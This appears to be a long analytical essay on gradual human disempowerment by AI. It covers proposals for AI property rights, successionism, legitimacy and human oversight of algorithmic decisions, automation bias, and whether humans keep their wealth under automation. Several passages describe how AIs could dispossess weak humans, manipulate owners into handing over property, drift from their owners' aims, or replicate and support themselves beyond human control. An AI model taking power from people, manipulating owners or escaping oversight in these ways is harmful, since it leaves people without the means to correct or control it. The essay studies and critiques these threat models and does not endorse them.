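Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who damage it, as companies already can. An AI could then sell its work and spend the pay on its own goals. Suppose peace without trade is worth 3 to each side, and a successful attack is worth 5 to the attacker. If trade added 1 a year for each side over ten years, and an attack would end it, lasting peace would be worth 13. The three rights depend on one another, because wages are worthless to an AI if its owner can take them back. A right against needless harm alone, like those some animals have, would do little for peace, since it would give the AI no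 lawful way to get what it wants.

Peace is still not guaranteed in this example, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking. Each side must trust the other to keep trading, and an AI would also have to believe that humans would not cancel its rights later. In a discussion with Barnett, a researcher who works on containing misaligned AI agreed that legal rights would make promises to pay AIs more believable, but thought these rights would only reduce the risk, since governments sometimes seize property. He wanted companies to pay their AIs and still oversee them to guard against misuse, as a bank does with its tellers.

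### Successors without experiences

If the successors felt nothing and cared about nothing, the universe could fill with busy factories that benefit nobody. In *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Barnett says he thinks such successors are unlikely. Consciousness seems widespread among animals, which suggests it is useful, and an AI that perceives the world and makes long-term plans might need it too. He adds that AIs trained on human data will probably share many human moral concepts. He also leans towards preference utilitarianism, the view that what matters morally is whether beings get what they want. On that view, an AI with rich preferences could matter even if it felt no pleasure or pain.

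Evidence from animals is a limited guide to software because animals share ancestors and nervous systems with humans, and software does not. Barnett's appeal to preferences depends on being able to tell a preference from a mere tendency. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, but opening a window does not wrong it. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) accept that some digital minds might have a claim to moral or political status, but warn that human norms will not always fit them.

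Successors could be conscious and still do little of value. In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it the world than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If extinction counts as zero, a good successor must produce at least 90% as much value as aligned AI. He guessed that unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to align it, though more thought could move that figure to zero or above 90%. On that 25% guess, a typical unaligned AI would fall well short of being a good successor.

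Christiano also thinks people are too quick to picture AIs as children, when it would be just as accurate to compare them to companies and imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz describes someone raising a similar worry with Hanson, who answered that people already want profit. The questioner replied that people mostly want profit as a means to other things, such as being liked. The same distinction separates Alexander's battery company from the pointless economy it turns into.

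Barnett is right that nobody has shown advanced AIs will have such dull goals. But the uncertainty strengthens Duvenaud's case for keeping humans in charge for now, since worthless successors might never give control back. Waiting also does moral harm if it holds back conscious beings. An AI's reactions may not settle whether it is conscious, since Christiano expects people to be able to build AIs designed to win sympathy.

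### Peace after humans are weak

Salib and Goldstein's argument works best while humans have something to sell. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* considers what happens once they don't. At first glance, an AI would take a person's property if it could gain more from it than the theft would cost and more than the person would produce with it. Suppose a farm yields 10 units to its human owner and 1,000 to a machine, and seizing it costs 50. The machine could pay the owner 100, ten times what the farm yields them, and keep 900, but stealing the farm would leave it with 950.

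Barnett replies that an ordinary person is already helpless against the rest of society but does not live in fear of it, because the law protects weak and strong people alike. Retired people live on savings without outcompeting anybody. The shared law Hanson envisions would give AIs a reason to preserve this protection. If newer AIs keep overtaking older ones, today's strong AI might protect weak owners because it expects to become one.

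A powerful group can apply one law to itself and another to everyone else. In 1832, the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Six years later, soldiers drove most of the Cherokee out, while American settlers went on enforcing contracts among themselves. The more tightly human property is tied into the law that AIs use with one another, the harder it would be for AIs to dispossess humans in the same way.

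Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who spoke with Sutton at the conference Rifat describes, said there were virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. The dodo is a counterexample, since sailors and the animals they brought to Mauritius wiped it out without malice.

Hanson also noted in 2009 that people born in a democracy might worry that large numbers of newcomers would vote to overturn the law protecting natives. A country has eighteen years' notice of each new generation of voters, but an AI might copy itself a million times in a day. Salib and Goldstein avoid this danger by proposing that AIs have the right to trade and own property but not to vote. Wealth can still buy political influence, though, so the protection is incomplete.

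In 2023, Hanson thought AIs were at least decades from being able to replace humans in most of today's work, which would leave plenty of time to build a shared law. Teslo (2026) reports in *Handing over humanity* that many people in San Francisco now expect self-improving AI within months. If they are right, AIs could become far stronger than people before either side had much practice living under the same law.

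### Consent

Someone at a large AI lab told Teslo that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI wasn't the outcome he preferred, but that he saw no other option. Teslo objects that even the optimistic plans leave people little room to determine their own future. The people who build the successors will have made a choice that billions of others never agreed to.

Successionists can answer that no generation asks permission from the last. Someone born in 1850 might have hated modern religion and family life but had no right to veto them. Aristocrats also had no right to keep ruling just because they would not agree to stop. If AIs are people in the moral sense, humanity has no more right to dominate them than aristocrats had to rule everyone else.

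This argument is a good answer to people who want to control such AIs forever. It is weaker against people who object to creating them, since nobody is wronged by not existing. Parents also raise children one family at a time, among neighbours who help shape them, whereas a few companies could create more minds than there are people. Barnett recommends giving AIs freedoms gradually, because their behaviour is much harder to predict than children's. A legislature could vote on each step, which would meet much of this objection if the companies waited for the vote.

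### Favouring one's own

In *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who decide that the universe would be better without us. He thought the question left for a human would be which side to be on. On this view, people may care more about human lives and projects without believing that humans matter more from the point of view of the universe, just as parents may save their own child first without thinking other children are worth less.

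Barnett would compare this loyalty to an aristocrat's loyalty to his class. The comparison is fair when loyalty is used to justify oppressing others. A parent may feed their own child first but may not keep the neighbour's child as a servant. So loyalty to humans supports setting aside land, income and legal protection for them, all of which they could have in Barnett's peaceful future. It is a much weaker reason for humans to control distant galaxies forever. Sutton similarly thinks people should work for their families and local goals and give up the feeling of being entitled to the whole future.

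However, some human projects need more than an income. A town that wants to keep its language alive needs a say in its schools, and a religious community may need the power to refuse a profitable use of its land. People could lose this control without anyone robbing them, and a larger income would not make up for the loss.

### Violence, theft and worthless successors

Barnett would restrict AIs that harmed others, much as the law restricts violent people. Hanson sees the danger as predation, and Sutton sees it as change imposed by force. Christiano also requires that the successors do something worthwhile with what they inherit. None of the four would intervene just because machines made most decisions or owned most of the wealth.

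If AI-run companies bought most of a country's farmland from willing sellers at good prices, Barnett would have no reason to stop them. He would have a reason if they bribed judges to cancel the remaining owners' deeds. His position is harder to apply if machines lawfully bid up the price of food until people could not afford to eat. That would put humans in the impoverished future he rejects without any theft, so his objection has to include ruinous poverty as well as crime.

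Enforcing that line would require courts and police that could still overrule the strongest AIs, and a human share of 1% might not pay for them. Barnett, like Critch, would therefore need protections in place early. This gives him a reason to watch humanity's declining influence, even though he does not think the decline is bad in itself.

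## The case for keeping final decisions with humans

Barnett would let machines make most decisions, though his peaceful future would need courts that could overrule the strongest AIs. Defenders of human decision-making want people to keep the final say on important matters, even where a machine would decide better. Some argue that this is necessary because a decision can be accurate and still be wrong to impose on somebody. Others mainly argue that it is feasible, since AI will spread slowly enough for supervision to keep pace. Anyone who thinks people must keep the final say but doubts that they can has good reason to be alarmed.

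### Decisions that nobody can contest

Suppose a benefits agency uses fraud-detection software that makes fewer mistakes than the officials it replaced, and the software stops a mother's payments. When she asks what she did wrong, the agency can tell her only that the software is good at identifying fraudsters.

The philosopher John Danaher discusses a similar system for catching tax evaders in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He defines algocracy as government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions, and so limit how people can take part in them. No machine has to seize power, and he doesn't intend the word as an insult. His argument concerns legitimacy, which a public decision needs in order to have rightful authority over the people it coerces:

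1. A legitimate procedure must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.
3. So that reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher adapts this from the political philosopher David Estlund's objection to rule by experts, which is that people would have to obey decisions whose reasons they could not follow, even though experts might govern better than voters. Danaher's software example is an Amazon warehouse, where an algorithm assigns each item to whatever shelf has space. The workers know what the system is for, but they cannot find anything without its directions. He thinks knowing a system's general purpose is not enough when the state uses force against someone. The mother must be able to examine and challenge the factors that counted against her, though she need not understand every line of code.

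Danaher doubts that governments will manage one obvious remedy, which is to build software that people can understand. Companies protect their algorithms as trade secrets, and agencies fear that people will game a system they understand. Machine-learning systems form their own rules, which even their programmers may be unable to explain. Each new program also runs on top of many older ones, so the result may depend on how they all interact.

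But Danaher does not conclude that a human must make every final decision. Algorithms can help an understaffed tax office catch cheats. He also takes seriously the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's suggestion that automation could protect minorities from prejudiced officials, although he notes that designers can build in their own prejudices. He doubts that human review solves the problem. A reviewer cannot check reasoning that nobody understands, and if only specialists understand it, citizens and judges have to trust the specialists. An official who approves a score without being able to explain it does not help the mother. Danaher's argument therefore supports a right to reasons and a hearing more strongly than it supports requiring a human to approve every decision.

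People can also need the right to challenge a decision when the algorithm is simple. Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged people's annual income over the year and demanded money back when the average did not match what they had reported to the benefits agency. The arithmetic was easy to follow, and it clearly failed for people with irregular work. Yet the government made recipients prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips that were years old. Humans had the final say throughout, but recipients needed the courts to get their money back. In 2020, after a legal challenge, the government agreed to refund about 470,000 debts. A royal commission later found that officials had pressed on despite doubts about whether the scheme was legal.

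### Living under a kind master

The other argument for "must" comes from republicanism, the political philosophy that Philip Pettit revived in *Republicanism* (1997). Pettit defines freedom as non-domination. A person is unfree if somebody else can interfere in their choices without being answerable to them, even if that power is never used. A slave with a kind master may do whatever he likes all his life, but only because the master allows it. *Just Freedom* (2014) uses the example of Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whose husband indulges her in nearly everything but could stop at any moment.

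Davidson's aligned AI could treat people better than Nora's husband treats her, but a republican would still object if people could do nothing about a change in its behavior. This objection does not depend on the machine making mistakes, so better testing would not answer it.

The objection applies less clearly to a machine that citizens could replace. Pettit thinks a state that can coerce its citizens dominates them only if they do not share control of how it uses that power. If voters could remove the benefits software at the next election, it would be more like a government they could dismiss than a master. But they could really remove it only if they could tell when it was treating people badly, and if the agency had another system, or enough trained officials, to take over without interrupting payments.

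Elections also do little for a claimant whom the software wrongly cuts off. If this happens to one claimant in 200, the other 199 may be happy to keep the software. Pettit therefore wants courts, ombudsmen and other ways for individuals to contest decisions between elections. Danaher's argument supports a similar conclusion, because voting a system out lets people participate but doesn't give the mother an explanation.

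Pettit also holds that only agents can dominate. An avalanche can trap a skier, but it does not dominate the skier as a kidnapper would. If the benefits software has no will, any domination comes from the people who can adjust it, such as a minister or the company that sold it. A machine that citizens could otherwise replace would then be dangerous mainly if one of those people could stop them. This brings the republican close to Davidson's worry about a few people holding all the power.

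Together, the two arguments require that people can challenge decisions made against them and can remove the system that makes those decisions. They don't require a human to make each decision, so they would permit a great deal of delegation, but not a handoff that nobody could reverse, however well the machines governed.

### What the 2026 proposals would forbid

Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, to AI. *Magnifica humanitas* (2026) does not treat technology as an enemy of humanity, but it does set limits. Leo XIV returned to the encyclical in October when he spoke to a meeting of the Pontifical Academy for Life. In that speech, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), he said that certain decisions must never be delegated, naming those that concern human life, freedom and the use of force. He warned that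 a person on a list of suspects or in a border-control database may be reduced to a piece of data. He also opposed giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, which Salib and Goldstein propose, because people who suffered harm would then confront a faceless entity.

The rule is looser than "never delegated" suggests. In the English wording quoted in *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026), such decisions must stay under "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight". This could let a machine decide while a human held only a veto. The word "informed" rules out an official who cannot explain the score. But the rule may not help the mother, because stopping her payments does not take her life or, on a narrow reading, her freedom.

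Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a broader principle a month later. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
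- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham's immediate concern was AI that improves itself without human direction, and he did not list decisions that machines may never make. Under the first guardrail, the benefits agency could automate every decision as long as somebody could spot a fault and intervene. Taken literally, though, the guardrail might forbid much more than he intends. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the heads of the government's AI Security Institute told him, in a letter dated the day before his statement, that nobody knows how to make a model consistently act as its developers intend. If they are right, countries could meet the guardrail only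 by keeping AI in roles where people could catch and undo its mistakes.

Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Benefits software that could clear its backlog only by skipping a required check would have to leave the backlog. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the 37-page document is meant to guide Microsoft's models from 2027.

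A model that followed this code perfectly would never take control from people, but the code would not stop people from giving control away. An agency could tell an obedient model to decide everything and then dismiss the officials who used to check it. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this. Of these three proposals, only the pope's would bar an agency from delegating some decisions.

### Whether people can keep up

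Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case that people can stay in charge. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in control. They argue that AI is a normal technology today, predict that it will remain one in the coming decades, and recommend treating it as one.

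Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products and getting organisations to change how they work. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and train people to work in new ways. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread even more slowly where mistakes can kill. One of their examples is a tool that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked good in its developer's tests, but missed two-thirds of the cases when independent researchers checked it in a hospital.

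Narayanan and Kapoor also expect human work to move towards controlling AI. Before the Industrial Revolution most work was manual, and later many people earned their living by operating and monitoring machines. They think mental work could change in the same way, with people specifying tasks and checking how AI systems carry them out. Companies would want this because badly controlled AI would make too many expensive mistakes. Engineers can control a system without watching its every action, for example by limiting which files it may open or installing a circuit breaker that halts it when something unusual happens.

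The two have since clarified the limits of their view. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) set out where they agreed with the forecasters behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development within a few years. Both sides accepted that AI able to do everything people do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, and that AI should not, for now, make important decisions or control critical systems.

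Research work at AI companies shifted to AI within months in 2026, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected such changes to take decades. Anthropic estimated that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. According to Faisal, OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding equity. People still supervised the work at Anthropic, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

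Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that AI labs are very unusual employers, because their staff build the tools, work mostly in software, and don't need a regulator to approve each change. AI is still spreading gradually through most other businesses. But slow adoption in hospitals and ministries protects people only as long as those institutions could control the AI. If the labs quickly produced systems far more capable than their supervisors, Narayanan and Kapoor's own condition for a normal technology would fail, even if half the world's offices had barely started using those systems.

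### How an approver becomes a rubber stamp

A human with the final say may approve whatever the machine proposes. Psychologists have studied automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated aid over other evidence, since the 1990s.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task. Half of them had a computer aid that warned them of problems and recommended responses. The aid was usually right, and the students also had gauges they knew were completely reliable. When the aid failed to warn of a problem, students using it noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

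Professionals do better, but not by enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort breast scans into standard categories, using suggestions they were told came from AI. The suggestions were correct for ten practice scans, then wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
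|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

People can become less effective at supervising a machine when it works better. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh found in 1993 that people monitoring an automated system of constant reliability caught about a third of its failures, while those monitoring one whose reliability varied caught about four-fifths. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI of different quality to help them assess job applications. Recruiters with better AI assessed the applications less accurately than those with worse AI because they put in less effort.

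These results are a serious problem for laws that rely on a human check. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight required. A human check may also do harm by reassuring the public about a bad system and leaving a junior official to take the blame.

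Reviewers who do more than rubber-stamp decisions can also introduce mistakes. Suppose the benefits software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 950 right. If officials performed like the very experienced radiologists, they would fix about 23 of the 50 mistakes but spoil about 170 of the correct decisions, leaving only about 800 right. Officials checking benefit claims might do much better than radiologists choosing between fine categories. Even so, once a machine is very accurate, a human who often overrules it will usually make the results worse. People who want humans to keep the final say therefore cannot argue from accuracy alone. They need Danaher's or Pettit's reasons, and they have to accept that some families will suffer from human mistakes the software would have avoided.

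### Giving the approver time, practice and power

Most of the studies put people in jobs that were badly designed for catching mistakes, so they do not show that every check must fail. One problem is that officials have too little time. An official who has to approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If a proper check takes 12 minutes, the same official can do only 40. The agency must then hire ten times as many officials or have them check a tenth of the cases, preferably those where a mistake would do the most damage, plus a random sample of the rest. A legal limit on the number of approvals per official would force the agency to make this choice openly.

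Practice also helps people catch a machine's errors. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy, people monitored an automated engine display while doing other tasks, and at first they missed most of its failures. Some were then assigned to do the automated task by hand for ten minutes. After the machine took over again, they caught significantly more failures than people who had never taken control. The benefits agency could have officials decide some cases without seeing the software's answer. It could also include cases with deliberately wrong recommendations, much as airport security systems show screeners images of weapons that are not in the bag.

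Responsibility can make people more careful. In another experiment, Skitka and colleagues found that students made fewer errors of this kind when they knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Crews of two, however, made about as many errors as people working alone. The Starbucks promotion in South Korea, which got past seven approvers, is the sort of failure we would expect from that finding.

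An approver also needs the power to stop the system. In Toyota's factories, any worker who sees a fault can pull a cord to call for help, and the line stops if nobody fixes the problem in time. The cord works because managers treat stoppages as normal and the factory can survive them. An official has less real power to refuse a system's recommendation if refusing means missing a target, as does a minister if switching off the benefits software would leave millions of people without money. The agency could keep enough trained staff to run by hand for a month, but this would be expensive and would look wasteful in every year that nothing went wrong.

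Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from short experiments with simple aids that could not produce arguments for their recommendations. A modern AI can give a fluent explanation for a wrong recommendation, and nobody knows how well officials would resist it after two years in the job. Green proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that an agency would have to show that its human checks work before it could use the software. That seems right, and it may mean that agencies have to wait before using the more capable systems.

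### Decisions that machines may never make

Critch and Kulveit look for signs that people are losing influence. Defenders of human decision-making would instead list in advance the decisions people must keep, and would intervene as soon as a machine made one of them, even if nobody had yet been harmed. This position is therefore easier to write into law than the others, but it depends on the list being written well.

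The arguments from legitimacy and domination apply to the use of power against people who have not agreed to it. "Decisions about human life" would be too broad a category, because it would include the implanted defibrillator, which shocks a dangerous heart rhythm within seconds without anyone's approval, and patients are glad that it does. A list of decisions to reserve for humans might include killing, imprisoning or deporting someone, taking a child from its parents, and cutting off the income a family lives on. Choosing human targets for weapons would also be on the list, though missile defences raise harder questions. On Pettit's argument, so would the decision to keep, change or remove the system itself, because every other safeguard depends on it.

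An agency can comply with such a list of human decisions and still let software largely determine the outcome. A judge may pass every sentence personally but follow a risk score almost every time. Police may make every arrest while software selects whom they look for, which is why the pope's remark about lists of suspects matters. The law would therefore have to cover the steps leading to a listed decision as well as the final approval.

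An agency can test whether its benefits officials still make the decisions by planting errors in the software's recommendations. This is a better test than the approval rate, because officials should approve most recommendations from a system that is right 99% of the time. If they let most of the planted errors through, the agency has delegated the decision, whatever its rules say, and it should stop using the software to cut off payments until officials can catch the errors again.

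## Whether competition would strip humans of wealth

People who no longer make any economic decisions could still own shares in the machines that do, and they might live well if those shares kept paying. In 2021, Critch and Christiano debated whether competition would let people keep that income, and part of their disagreement was about arithmetic.

### Saving less and earning less

Owners who spend some of their income on human needs lose ground to machines that reinvest everything. Suppose everyone lives on capital income and earns the same return, r. An owner who reinvests a fraction s of their income grows their wealth at a rate of s × r. The economy as a whole reinvests an average fraction S, so it grows at S × r. By the time the economy has grown G-fold, the owner's wealth has grown by G^(s/S), and they keep this fraction of their original share:

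G^(−(1 − s/S))

In Christiano's example, the average saving rate is 99%, one owner saves 95%, and the economy grows 10,000-fold. He said the owner's share would fall by about half, but by the formula it falls by 31%. An owner who saves only 50% keeps about 1% of their original share, but is still about 100 times richer than at the start.

The formula underestimates the future wealth of people who spend mainly on necessities, because it holds their saving rate fixed. Someone who spends half their income on food and housing would need only 0.5% of their income for the same things if it grew 100-fold and prices stayed the same. But a family that always spent its whole income would never get richer, and its share would shrink towards nothing.

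Critch was more worried about returns. A firm that drops its human checks can act faster, so an owner who insists on them may earn less. If that owner earns 8% a year while everyone else earns 10%, and all of them reinvest everything, the owner's wealth grows 47-fold in 50 years while the economy grows 117-fold. The owner keeps about 40% of their original share. After 10,000-fold growth, which would take about 97 years at 10%, the comparison looks like this:

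| Owner | Share kept | Growth in the owner's wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Saves 95% when the average is 99% | 69% | 6,900-fold |
| Saves 50% when the average is 99% | 1% | 100-fold |
| Earns 8% when the average is 10% | 17% | 1,700-fold |

Wealth grows at s × r, so saving and returns affect it equally. The gap in saving should narrow as owners get richer, because keeping people alive and comfortable costs a limited amount, but the gap in returns could widen. A day's delay for human review does little harm when deals take a month to negotiate, but might be ruinous when they take a second.

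Christiano's reassurance about saving doesn't answer Critch's worry about returns. His better answer is that an aligned firm wouldn't need checks, so owners would pay for checks only if they distrusted the machine. Even if careful owners' share of wealth shrank, the difference might go to careless humans rather than machines.

### When small errors compound

An owner who drops the checks on a machine relies on it to keep doing what they want. Critch gives the example of a system that is 99.99% reliable at each step, which would make about 100 mistakes in a million steps. How much those mistakes matter depends on what happens after each one.

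If an investment system makes a million separate loans of equal size and 100 go bad, the owner loses at most a ten-thousandth of the money. Most of the system's trades are separate in this way. But when each step starts from the result of the last, an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. This can happen when the system designs its own replacement, which may inherit its faults and add new ones.

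Regular correction can stop errors from building up. Suppose a company's software drifts 2% further from its owner's aims every year. After 50 years without correction, only about 36% of the original purpose would be left. If the owner reviewed the software every year and reversed half of the accumulated drift, the total would never reach 4%. But this works only if the owner still knows what the software was supposed to do and can still change it. Critch expects competition to eliminate these reviews. He allows that a sufficiently well-aligned system might correct itself, but doubts that many would be close enough to perfect to do so.

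Owners are more likely to notice errors that cost them money than errors in what the company does. A shareholder can see that a dividend has not arrived but may not know that the company has begun buying farmland that people need. Compounding errors are therefore a stronger reason to expect people to lose control than to lose their wealth.

### Would capital income be enough?

Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that humans would stay rich in each of the cases he considers. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, competition might push their pay down to their running costs, leaving them nothing to save. If they earned more, governments could tax away more than half of their earnings and give the money to people. Davidson also sees no competitive reason for machines to own capital, since a human can tell an AI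 to make as much money as possible and never check on it.

A critic replied that, by the same logic, competition should leave companies with nothing to invest, yet some companies earn more than their costs and build lasting advantages. AIs might do the same, and might also avoid tax by disguising things they wanted for themselves as business expenses. Davidson accepted that AI wages would probably not fall all the way to running costs, but expected them to come close.

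Millidge (2024) argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that humans would lose their share of the economy even if they began by owning everything and nobody broke the law. Like the landed aristocracy before industrialisation, they would own the old kinds of capital while most growth came from new ones. They could try to buy a little of everything, as an index fund does, but the fastest-growing firms are often young, private and able to expand without much outside money. Investors also can't predict exactly how much each new business will earn, so they can't charge it the most it could pay for capital. Independent AIs could save and invest what the investors failed to collect.

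Millidge points out that even if existing owners lost only 1% of the value to newcomers in each round of growth, the loss would compound. He guesses that the real figure is probably above 50%. Under the savings formula, owners who lost 1% of their returns would keep about 91% of their share after 10,000-fold growth, while owners who lost half would keep about 1%. A 1% loss would worry few people, so the argument depends on the higher guess, which Millidge supports with history but no measurements.

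In the past, the newcomers were also people, so humanity as a whole lost nothing when a founder became a billionaire using other people's savings. Humanity's share of wealth shrinks only if machines can keep what they earn. Millidge sees little economic incentive to build AIs that act for themselves, but expects them to appear through mistakes, malice or a gradual increase in autonomy. He would therefore prevent any population of AIs from replicating, trading and supporting itself independently.

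Even if that failed, Millidge thinks almost everyone might live far better than today. He worries more that ownership gives investors little control. Someone with small stakes in thousands of companies has little reason to study any one of them, while the managers know their company well and care deeply about it. AI managers would also be faster and better at coordinating with one another. Humans might therefore become unable, in practice, to regain control while they still legally owned nearly everything.

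Citing Millidge, Kulveit replied to Davidson that owning a share of everything would be hard during a radical change in technology. Davidson answered that people could have AIs invest for them, much as venture capitalists do now. Another participant, writing on Kulveit's behalf, pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI in 2025, however good their advice. But such rules would keep out most AIs too. Davidson concluded that the rules would concentrate wealth among the people allowed to invest, which seems right unless AIs inside those companies could own part of them.

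### When the owner cannot go back to work

All of these calculations assume that owners keep their property. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, a February 2026 essay, Kulveit points out that a property right is often just a row in a database run by a state or a company, and that it has value only while somebody with enough power enforces it. Economists can usually take this enforcement for granted, but Kulveit thinks they can't when the change they are studying might also transform governments and armies.

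Davidson asked why the risk of losing property would matter more than it does now, when property already depends on the state. The reply on Kulveit's behalf was that wages now limit the damage. A worker who loses their savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. In an economy without wages, everyone would be in the pensioner's position. If the chance of losing everything were 1% a year, an owner would have about a 37% chance of still having their property after a century. A high saving rate wouldn't help, since a government or thief that took the property would take the savings too.

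People might also give their property away. Kulveit compares a person dealing with much more capable AIs to a five-year-old whose parents can change what the child wants, often just by pointing out consequences. An owner whose AI adviser had that much influence might happily sign over a fortune. The law protects children from some influences, and Kulveit suggests that adults might need similar protection.

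Kulveit warns that long chains of assumptions make economic forecasts unreliable. If a conclusion depends on ten assumptions and each has a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 0.6%. That calculation treats the assumptions as independent and assumes that a mistake in any one would overturn the conclusion. The warning applies equally to predictions that humans will lose everything.

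### Most people own very little

Humanity could keep nearly all of its wealth while most people had almost none. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay from the economist Philip Trammell's newsletter, reports that the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the publicly traded shares held by US households, while the poorest half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorest half hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. A cheap house in Kansas City would probably gain little value from automation, because it isn't used to produce robots, computers or energy.

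Until now, rising wages have limited this kind of inequality. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich accumulate more hammers, each hammer earns less and workers become more valuable. If robots could swing the hammers, capital could keep accumulating without driving up wages. The essay argues that nearly everything would eventually belong to people who were rich when the change came, saved the most and invested best, or to their heirs.

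Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* gives a slightly gentler version. If everyone had equally good AI investment advisers, everyone would earn the same return, and the distribution of wealth would stay roughly as it was. But someone who began with nothing would still have nothing. Large investors may also get higher returns. According to Trammell's essay, private companies, which most small investors can't buy into, held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today.

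Patient savers do not already own the world, Christiano explains in *Machine intelligence and capital*, because people are the most important resource and nobody can control the next generation by owning a great deal today. Heirs spend the money, and talented newcomers build new fortunes. Machines that did all the work would remove much of this obstacle, because the wealthy could buy the inventors and managers of the future and tell them what to do. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns of a static society with a locked-in ruling caste, which would be a loss even if everyone were comfortable.

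Trammell's essay leaves out the possibility of AIs owning capital themselves. In a comment on it, a researcher who worked on the 2025 gradual disempowerment paper predicted that humanity's share would fall to roughly zero. The two forecasts differ on who would end up with the wealth, but under either one, a family that owns a small house and a few shares would get little. Davidson's argument that humans would remain rich also applies only to humans as a group.

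### What happens to wages in the models

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models what people might earn from work after full automation. Its main assumptions are that AI can do any job given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. In a competitive market, an employer would then pay a person no more than it would cost to have a machine do the same work.

Suppose all human work is worth 10 units of computing power and computers supply another 10. Workers then receive half of all income. If computers later supply 990 units, workers receive 1%, even though their wages have not fallen. Restrepo finds that wages would on average be higher than before AI that could do human work existed, but would stop rising with the economy. Labour's share of income would approach zero, and most income would go to the owners of the computers, whom his model doesn't identify.

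*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) relaxes the assumption that all types of work cost about the same to automate. Walking and handling objects are easy for people but may take enormous amounts of computing power to automate, while mathematics takes relatively little. If essential physical work stayed expensive enough to automate, humans could keep a positive share of income for a long time, or forever if computing power stopped growing or machines could never do the work.

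Wages can rise even while labour's share of income falls. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, show that in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, there is a labour share at which wages are highest. They estimate that labour's share is above that level in all twelve industrialised countries they studied, so more automation should raise wages there. But once labour's share fell below that level, further automation would reduce wages. Their result does not apply to full automation.

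Workers also help to pay for automation by saving part of their wages. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) defines "breakaway" as the point at which income from machines can finance further automation without those savings. Suppose automation needs 20 units of investment a year. Owners of machines receive 60 units and save a quarter, or 15, while workers receive 40 and save an eighth, or 5. If more automation reduced total output from 100 to 95 but raised the owners' income to 80, the owners' savings alone would cover the 20. An economy can therefore move closer to breakaway even while its output shrinks.

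This model makes part of Critch's production web more precise by showing when an economy could keep automating without workers' money. But the owners in the model could all be human. Edhan and Hellman also find that adding artificial labour lowers workers' income if it can easily replace them, but raises their income if it mostly complements them. Breakaway would reduce workers' economic influence but might not make them poor.

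### Taxing machines while people still can

If most people own little and wages matter less, taxes would have to do much of the work of keeping them out of poverty. Today's governments rely heavily on taxing labour. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* gives a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that labour taxes could raise as a fraction of national output:

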